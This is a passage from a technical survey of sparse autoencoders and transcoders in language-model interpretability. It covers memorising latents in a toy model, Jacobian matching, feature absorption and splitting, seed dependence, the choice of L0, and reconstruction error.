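The transcoder's error is never more than $1/64$, but a researcher who studied it would find four units that respond to different strengths of the same thing, where the network has one unit that multiplies. The transcoder also matches the network's slope less closely than its values. The true slope $2t$ rises smoothly from 0 to 2, while the transcoder's slope jumps from $1/4$ to $3/4$, $5/4$ and then $7/4$, and is off by as much as $1/4$.

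Four straight pieces are a fair description of a curve, so using them could be considered just a difference in notation. That is harder to argue for a transcoder that memorises.

### The absolute-value toy model

The standard example comes from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Chris Olah of Anthropic asks readers to treat like early results at a lab meeting. He observes that the move from SAEs to transcoders was a move from modelling representation to modelling computation, and says he had underappreciated how radical this change was. A dictionary that is supposed to describe a computation can be wrong about it, whereas one that only describes activations may just be inconvenient.

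Each transcoder has to reproduce its layer's true output after a single nonlinearity, which limits how wrong it can be about the layer's mechanism. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The toy model tests whether a transcoder can still go wrong within one step. Cross-layer transcoders have a looser constraint, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a Boolean toy model they can rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps.

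The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer with squared error and a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies tanh to the latents' sizes, so it is closer to a count of active latents than the ordinary $L_1$ penalty is. The transcoder learned almost exactly the right latents, one for positive values of each $x_i$ and one for negative values.

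Then he made one input much more common than the rest. The special input is $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, and in one run it made up 5% of the data. The layer is unchanged and doesn't treat $p$ differently from any other input. But the transcoder now learned an extra latent of the form

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which is active on $p$ and outputs $p$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the special input, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the extra latent has the value 1 and outputs exactly $p$. On other inputs it is active only if $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ exceeds 2. If each number is nonzero a tenth of the time, that happens about once in 48,000 inputs. The three ordinary latents for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ must now be zero on $p$, or the output would be $2p$. The latent for $x_1$ could become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, which is zero on $p$ but still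 equals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero. Olah found the same arrangement in the trained transcoder, whose ordinary latents had rotated so that they didn't activate on $p$. The transcoder now needs one active latent on $p$ instead of three, but it makes errors on some other inputs. For example, if $x_2 = -0.5$ and the other numbers are zero, the altered latent wrongly adds 0.3 to $y_1$.

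The saving grows with how often $p$ occurs and how heavily training penalises active latents. Olah varied both and found that their product determines whether the transcoder forms latents that memorise repeated inputs, so both repetition and a penalty are needed. Both are present in practice, because large text collections contain many repeated passages and every transcoder has some pressure towards sparsity. The model itself may also have memorised a repeated passage, in which case a latent for that passage would be correct. The transcoder's loss does not distinguish this case from one where only the transcoder has memorised the passage.

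The transcoder is accurate on $p$, but it computes the output differently from the layer. If $x_3$ in $p$ is changed from 1 to 0, the layer's output goes from $(1,1,1)$ to $(1,1,0)$, while the transcoder's output, with the invented weights above, goes to $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$. Someone who used the transcoder to predict the effect of removing the third property would wrongly conclude that the layer handles the three properties together.

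### Matching derivatives

The change to $x_3$ gives the memorising latent away, which suggests testing small changes everywhere. The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a layer is the table of its local derivatives, with entry $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$. At $p$, and for the first three numbers, the absolute-value layer and the memorising transcoder have the Jacobians

$$J_{\mathrm{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

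Each output depends only on its own input in the layer but on all three inputs in the transcoder. The transcoder's output error is zero, but the squared differences between the two tables add up to 6.

Jacobian matching adds this sum, $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2$, to the transcoder's loss. Computing whole Jacobians at every token would take far too much computation, so Olah uses a random vector $v$ instead. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then for any matrix $M$ the average of $\lVert Mv \rVert_2^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $M$, because the cross terms average to zero. So it's enough to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small step in one random direction per input. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, although some other latents stayed slightly rotated.

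The extra term separates networks A and B, which no input–output loss on these data could do, even with more data of the same kind. On both inputs in the data, network A has derivatives $(1,-1)$ and network B has $(2,0)$. The term can use this difference because a researcher can compute the real MLP's derivative in any direction, including directions in which the data never vary. That calculation uses the MLP's weights, so the loss depends on more than recorded activations.

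Jacobian matching still can't distinguish A from the network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ with two ReLU neurons, because both have the same derivatives wherever the derivatives exist. It works better in most ReLU layers. The Jacobian there is the sum, over active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so when an input crosses a neuron's threshold, the Jacobian jumps by that neuron's contribution. Jacobian matching misses two neurons only if their jumps cancel, as they do here, or if the data lie on one side of the threshold.

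A transcoder can also keep its sparsity penalty low by using latents that are barely active but strongly affect its slope, much as some image classifiers learn to hide their gradients from attackers. A latent computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x - 4.99)$ has the value 0.01 at $x = 1$, so it adds little to an $L_1$ penalty, but it adds 5 to the slope. The tanh penalty reduces the incentive to do this, and Olah suggests that penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian might help further.

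The most awkward limit on matching a layer's Jacobian comes from superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that it also uses for other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to copy the weak directions too, which would clutter a researcher's account of the feature. Some mismatch is therefore desirable, but nobody can say in advance how much, so the Jacobian is more useful for spotting possible problems than as a target to match.

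### Latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied this test to 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They asked how many latents are copies of single MLP neurons. The result poses some difficulty for both sides of the dispute.

A gated neuron reads two directions, and a latent could copy it in two ways. Because $g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$, the neuron is strongly positive when $g + u$ is large and strongly negative when $g - u$ is large. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units. Up to sign, one reads the sum of the neuron's rows in $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, the other reads their difference, and both write along its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. They count a latent as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder both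 have a cosine similarity above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. In most of the transcoders these latents form a separate cluster, so the threshold isn't arbitrary, but it does affect the totals.

| Transcoder for | Share of dictionary | Share of activity | Share of activity, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
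| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 52% |

The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.6 at one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers. The Gemma rows use the sparser of the released transcoders. Neuron-like latents make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of the activity, because they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They are usually much less common in early layers.

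The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, treating each as one long list of numbers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron-like latents alone, and about 0.05 for all the other latents together. Across the Gemma models, the similarity for the other latents was usually around 0.1, except in the last few layers.

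A similarity of 0.3 is low, since even with the best rescaling it leaves 91% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian unaccounted for. Part of this is unavoidable because 50 active latents can't reproduce a matrix with thousands of independent directions. But the MLP's own 50 most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers, and came close to the best possible score for that number.

The contrast between the two groups of latents is partly expected, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, and a latent with nearly the same weights as an active neuron is bound to resemble part of it. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the other latents add almost nothing. A latent that combined several neurons in the way the network uses them should have made a noticeable contribution.

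### Real units, or units we already had

These results can be taken as favorable to transcoders, which found individual neurons without being trained on any information about them. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with a matching decoder direction rose from 78% in a transcoder with 32,000 latents to 93% in one with 256,000. So imitating a layer's outputs on ordinary text can recover pieces of its mechanism, even though other mechanisms could produce the same outputs.

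Training a network to imitate a layer's input and output doesn't reliably recover the layer's mechanism, even in the most favourable case. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a second MLP to imitate layer 17 of the same model. It had the same form and number of neurons as the original, so it could have copied it exactly. After training, it left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in it at the 0.7 threshold. With half as many neurons in the second MLP, only 28.2% had a match.

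A more pessimistic interpretation is that transcoders mostly recover units that could be read directly from the weights without any training. In one type of transcoder, the latents that weren't neuron-like stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of latents with encoders resembling a neuron (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries with such different encoders can't both be the right account of the layer, and we can't use the loss to choose between them because it is the same for both. The researchers also kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction, which matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did. However, this comparison favors the neurons, because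 the correction was trained partly to match those predictions, while the transcoders were used as released, without further training.

Some of the evidence counts against this argument. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to common word pairs such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen latent contained the right pair for 75.6% of the 1,500 pairs tested, while the text that most activated the chosen neurons almost never did. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", the model used one neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent", another for colours in general, and a third for words that sound like "red", such as "ted". Transcoder latents combined these into units for "red" alone. The claim that only neuron-like latents recur when training starts from a different random seed also holds better for one type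 of transcoder than another. With the JumpReLU nonlinearity and 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron-like, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves at least 54,000 stable latents unexplained.

Their arithmetic case is also less clear-cut than their summary suggests. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of activation space, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the 63 cut it only to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They conclude that the 24 are artefacts, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as a backup.

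The neuron-like latents are plausible parts of the mechanism, mostly because researchers can check them against the weights. The others may be useful combinations of neurons or leftovers of training. The Jacobian results are a reason to doubt them but don't refute them, because the test only covers very small changes and gives little weight to weak but important directions. All this is clearest in the later layers. In earlier layers, where copies of neurons are rare, transcoders might be doing something more valuable or less faithful.

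### What a good fit supports

A low error on the training distribution shows only that the transcoder's output is close to the layer's on most text of that kind. For example, if the average squared error is 1% of the average squared output, at most 1% of tokens can have a squared error as large as the average squared output. In a billion tokens, that is still up to ten million, and we can't tell which ones from the loss.

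Closely matching a layer's output also doesn't guarantee that later layers will compute the same thing from it. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to capture how fine-tuning a mathematics model to produce long chains of reasoning had changed its MLPs. For one term in their loss, they ran some layers of the original and the remaining layers of the imitation, in both orders, and compared the final predictions. Without this term, the internal activations still matched well, but the predictions got substantially worse when they swapped in only some of the imitation's layers.

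A transcoder's error on its training distribution guarantees nothing about its error on other inputs, and those inputs include more than strange prompts. Circuits are interesting largely because researchers can use them to predict what would have happened if some latent had been off. Switching off a latent often produces a combination of activations that no ordinary text produces, just as changing $x_3$ did in the toy model. So training often never tests the prediction a researcher most wants from a transcoder, and the way to test it is to make the same change in the original network. Hu and colleagues did this with about 5,600 latents they had linked to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing the latents from the imitation more than halved the length of its answers. Suppressing the same directions in the original model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced their accuracy.

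## Feature splitting, absorption and the lack of a single correct dictionary

Researchers have to choose how many latents a dictionary has, and they cannot determine the right number from the network. If latents matched the network's own features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add the ones it lacked. Often it replaces some of them instead. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

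In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one, and adding them up usually recovers it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmless case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L".

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting, and it happens within one dictionary rather than between two. The general latent's description still seems right, but the latent does not activate on some inputs that fit the description, because a more specific latent represents its direction on those inputs instead. Someone who collected every latent that looks like "starts with S" would therefore still miss some words that start with S.

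### How the sparsity penalty silences a latent

Let $p$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and let $c$ be the direction of a specific one, such as "is the word *short*". Both have length one, and they are at right angles. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation is $p$ for other S words and $p + c$ for "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct $p + c$ exactly:

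| Dictionary | General latent | Specific latent | $L_0$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | $\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary also reconstructs the other S words. Its general latent can compute $(p - c)\cdot h$, which is 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$, and its specific latent can compute $\sqrt2\,c\cdot h$, which is 0 on $p$ and $\sqrt2$ on $p + c$. Neither dictionary makes a reconstruction error, but the second has a lower penalty whenever "short" appears because its general latent is off, even though the word starts with S.

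Training can slide from one dictionary to the other. If the specific latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general feature, the penalty on $p + c$ is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls all the way from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for decoder directions of any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. The proof covers only this one path, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best of all possible solutions.

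Simulations by Chanin and colleagues suggest that training does lead to absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations built from four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. Superposition can't be the cause, since 50 dimensions have room for all four features. When the size of the general feature varied a little, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption.

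### Words that start with S

To look for absorption, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction separating words that start with that letter from the rest. One dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active, had a latent that detected S words with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S words detected, and 1 is perfect.) This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

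The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for other letters. Shi and colleagues reported a fall of more than 6 for the "short" latent and less than 0.5 for every other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before zeroing it, the effect disappeared.

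That last result suggests that later layers use the same direction in "short" as in other S words, so the dictionary represents one network signal with two latents. A researcher who traced the spelling circuit through latents would need an extra latent for every absorbed word. Worse, switching off the "starts with S" latent on "short" changes nothing, because it is already off, so the researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there.

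We don't know how common absorption is. In some dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly, and it was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries for small Qwen and Llama models. But the rate depends on three thresholds set by hand and covers a single spelling task. It also can't be measured after layer 17, because by then Gemma has moved the letter information to a different token. Chanin and colleagues think they underestimate absorption, since they count only cases with one dominant absorbing latent. Shi and colleagues point out that there is no estimate of false positives.

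### Larger dictionaries and composite latents

Some researchers had hoped that dictionaries would approach a final list of units as they grew. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a unique, complete list of units that don't break down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching.

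The 1,536-latent dictionary has 657 latents with no close match in the smallest dictionary, meaning that no decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with theirs. Adding latents like these to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its reconstruction error, so it had missed something. When one of them, which responds to the phrase "make sure", is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

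Latents that had a close match in the smaller dictionary increased the reconstruction error when added to it, because the reconstruction then included the same feature twice. Replacing the matches with these latents reduced the error on average. Some of these latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which is the reverse of splitting. This looks more like the "red square" problem, in which a dictionary merges colour and shape so that fewer latents have to be active.

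Leask and colleagues investigated these composites with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE as if they were activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each of the other SAE's 49,152 directions with about four of them. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

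This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be decomposed, but weaker evidence that the network uses the resulting parts. The direction for Einstein might lie near those for science and Germany even if the network uses "Einstein" as a single unit. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and it is biased toward sparse descriptions, as is the dictionary it decomposes. Shi and colleagues add that the method uses only decoder weights and doesn't test activations or interventions.

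Features can split even when they have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with only two. A researcher who saw those 1,000 latents might look for fine distinctions within the clusters that don't exist.

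### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for an MLP in Pythia 160M (32,768 latents) and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents).

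Low overlap doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Suppose Llama's MLP represented 437,000 features and each SAE correctly found a random 131,072 of them. Two SAEs would then share about 30% of their features. Many of the unshared latents have clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although even dictionaries kept near random directions can be readable.

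Other results fit this explanation badly. If each SAE's latents were a random sample from a fixed list of features, larger SAEs would overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. They also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP. Random sampling with 42% overlap would leave about 1% of an SAE's latents without a counterpart in any of the other eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), but the actual figure was about 35%. A list with a few common features and a very large number of rare ones could explain that figure, and the rarest latents were the least shared. Even then, a single SAE would contain an arbitrary sample of the rare features.

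SAEs trained with an $L_1$ penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and smaller SAEs agreed more than larger ones. Shi and colleagues report a control by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the latents in one 3,072-latent SAE had a match in another trained from a different seed, though this test compared only decoder directions.

Shi and colleagues also describe a milder interpretation by Gerasimov and colleagues, in whose experiments the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents had weak effects individually, but together they filled similar low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run. If a network spreads some information over a plane, many pairs of directions describe that plane equally well, and each run may learn a different pair. In that case, the SAEs represent the information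 in the same plane and differ only in how they divide it into directions.

The usual scores don't show any of this. Two dictionaries can preserve a model's predictions about equally well while having almost no latents in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on only 5 million tokens came close to the reference on loss recovered, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

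### The choice of L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that choosing the wrong number of active latents ($L_0$) changes the directions a dictionary learns, although researchers often treat this number as only a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their 2026 results, which Shi and colleagues summarise, dictionaries with too few active latents learned mixtures of correlated features, and those with too many could learn other kinds of mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used dictionaries have too low an $L_0$.

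A small case with invented numbers shows why too low an $L_0$ does this. Let $a$ and $b$ be two feature directions at right angles, each of length one. Only $a$ is present on 10% of inputs, only $b$ on another 10%, both on 5%, and neither on the rest. A TopK dictionary has two latents but may use only one at a time. If the latents point along $a$ and $b$, the dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.05. Now tilt the second latent 22.5 degrees from $b$ towards $a$. It is slightly wrong when only $b$ is present but much better when both are, and the average error falls to

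$$0.1\,\sin^2 22.5^\circ + 0.05 \cdot 2\sin^2 22.5^\circ \approx 0.029.$$

The tilted latent has the lower loss, so training hasn't failed here. The distortion comes from the researcher's decision to allow only one active latent, and allowing two would remove it.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, and the number probably varies from token to token. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, the letter latents worked best with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though results also varied by letter. The total number of latents is similarly hard to choose. Shi and colleagues describe feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features because this reduces reconstruction error. Adding latents reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption.

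### Relations between directions

Even with the right directions, a list of them can leave out how they relate to one another. Days of the week are the standard example. Imagine that a network places day $k$ on a circle, at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The network can then work out "four days later" for any day by rotating the circle four sevenths of a turn. A dictionary with one latent per day reconstructs all seven points perfectly, with one latent active at a time. But a researcher who treats the latents as separate items would need a table with 49 entries, one for each pair of starting day and number of days, to describe what the network does with a single rule.

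Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days, months and years in GPT-2 small, and of days and months in Mistral 7B. According to Shi and colleagues, replacing just the circular part of the activation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. This shows that the circle carries the relevant information, but not that the network computes by rotation. GPT-2 small has clean circles but answers only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Prieto and colleagues showed that squeezing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space can produce a similar circle, in which case the separate directions would be the more basic description.

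The decoder directions in the example still reflect how the days are related. Neighbouring days have a cosine of about 0.62 and more distant days have lower ones, so one could rebuild the circle from the seven latents. In practice, the decoder directions may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues could not pick out the latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B using cosines between decoder directions, but they could using statistics on which latents fire together. Most of their dictionaries also described the sequence of years in two ways at once, with some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Both are reasonable ways to divide a curve that has no divisions of its own.

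### Hierarchies and stable latents

Splitting can be defended on the grounds that concepts form hierarchies. Algebra is a kind of mathematics, and a network could represent both. On this view, a larger dictionary gains something by including a feature for algebra, and its only fault is losing the feature for mathematics.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the lack of a single correct dictionary is temporary. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list. They prove that this list is essentially unique if features also occur in every combination and in freely varying amounts, and if a technical condition keeps different combinations from looking alike. No other dictionary can then describe every activation with fewer than $K$ active latents, and a dictionary with fewer latents than the list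 has directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

The theorem doesn't cover the example of $p$ and $c$, because $c$ never occurs without $p$. For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a large enough dictionary finds when the general and specific features are active, though not necessarily their exact directions. This is compatible with the absorption result because the two rest on different assumptions. The merged latent works only if it adds the right amount of $p$. If $c$ can have size 1 while $p$ has size 0.5, the merged latent adds too much, and the general latent can't subtract the excess because it can't be negative. Peng and colleagues let the specific feature be larger than the general one, which rules absorption out. Whether absorption occurs in real networks therefore depends partly on how freely the sizes of their features vary.

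Their experiments used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

They also compared how well SAEs of different sizes detected a general prefix. In the 512-latent SAE, a latent for text starting with "a" fired on 96% of the cases starting with "ab". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of them, and a new "ab" latent fired on most of the rest. The new latent's direction was largely a mixture of "ab" and "a", much like the merged latent above. Detection of the general prefix improved again in the largest SAEs. The drop disappeared when the researchers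 gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so much of this splitting may come from setting $L_0$ too low.

These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on something. But they come from embedding models, and splitting may be different inside a model that generates text. They also compare SAEs that differ in size or training data, not in seed. In Paulo and Belrose's seed experiments, SAEs with more active latents agreed less, so raising $L_0$ is unlikely to remove all the disagreement between seeds.

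Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep several levels of a hierarchy in one dictionary. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat h_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $\hat h_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $M$ is a set of sizes chosen in advance. Suppose the smallest group contains the general latent for $p$ but not the specific one. If the general latent goes silent on $p + c$, the squared error of that group rises from 1 to 2, while the penalty falls by only $0.59\lambda$. Absorption then pays only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7, which is a very strong penalty.

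The smallest group is a small dictionary, though, so training it on reconstruction can cause hedging, where one direction mixes correlated features. If a fifth of S words contained $c$, the best single direction for reconstructing them would be about 13 degrees from $p$, tilted toward $c$. Shi and colleagues also observe that the nesting builds in a hierarchy, so finding one in the trained dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

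### Whether the lack of a unique dictionary rules out a mechanism

Critics sometimes move quickly from "there is no unique dictionary" to "the dictionary hasn't found the mechanism". This doesn't follow. Of many dictionaries with the same loss, one might happen to match the network's own units. Several can even be correct at once about some steps. If a later matrix $W$ reads the activation, then

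$$W h \approx \sum_i z_i\, W v_i$$

for any dictionary that reconstructs $h$ well, so each one accounts for the result of that linear step equally well. The differences begin to matter at the nonlinearities. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot h)$ reads the particular direction $u$, and a dictionary that spreads $u$ over fifty latents gives a much longer account of the neuron than one with a latent along $u$.

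Even if there were a single best dictionary, it wouldn't show how a network computes its activations, because networks A and B compute the same activations in different ways and would share that dictionary. The theorem of Peng and colleagues is about the best description of a representation, so it doesn't cover how a network computes one.

A claim about the steps of a computation needs evidence from the rest of the network, and such evidence is scarce for split latents. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, at least ten latents together marked which of two positions a name occupied, and each responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that those latents play separate causal roles and found none. Methods that decompose the weights also require a choice of how many parts to allow, so claims about those parts need the same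 kind of evidence.

Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations and choosing its size to suit the task. This is sensible for finding or steering a concept, where coarse and fine latents can both work well. But it means giving up the claim that latents are the network's own parts, at least until someone tests it. For the two latents that respond to "l" and "L", one could test whether any later neuron or attention head reacts to one and not the other. If any does, the network uses the distinction, but if they all respond only to what the two latents have in common, the split is an artifact of the dictionary.

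## What the dictionary leaves unexplained

A dictionary of any size or random seed reproduces only part of each activation $h$. The difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, $e = h - \hat h$, is called the reconstruction error, or dark matter. If the network uses something in $e$, an explanation of its computation in terms of latents omits it, and better labels for the latents won't fix that.

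### Why a high score can mislead

Variance explained compares squared lengths, which makes an error look small. When a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the average squared error is a tenth of the average squared length of the centred activation $h - \bar h$. A typical error is then $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ times as long as the centred activation, and when the dictionary explains 99%, a typical error is still a tenth as long.

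The score also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much later layers depend on it. Suppose the activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A dictionary that reproduces the first direction perfectly and omits the second would explain 99% of the variance but lose the information used to choose the verb.

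Some language models come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study the unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions and attract attention to those tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

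$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_{\mathrm{rest}},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_{\mathrm{rest}}$ are the unexplained shares along that direction and outside it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, $1-w$ is only about 0.0011, and the SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly. They explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Many released dictionaries largely avoid this distortion, partly because their makers rescaled the activations before training. In Gemma Scope, for example, $u_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is typically at most 5% larger than $u$, so the distortion barely affects the studies of Gemma described below. The distortion is about twice as large in Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2.

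### The cost in pretraining compute

Scores based on the model's behaviour can also overstate a dictionary's quality. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but this was measured against a baseline that replaces the layer's activations with zeros, which inflates the score.

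Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure. They take the model's loss with the SAE inserted and ask how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with that loss. The measure is that compute divided by the compute used to pretrain the original model. For GPT-4 it was about 10%.

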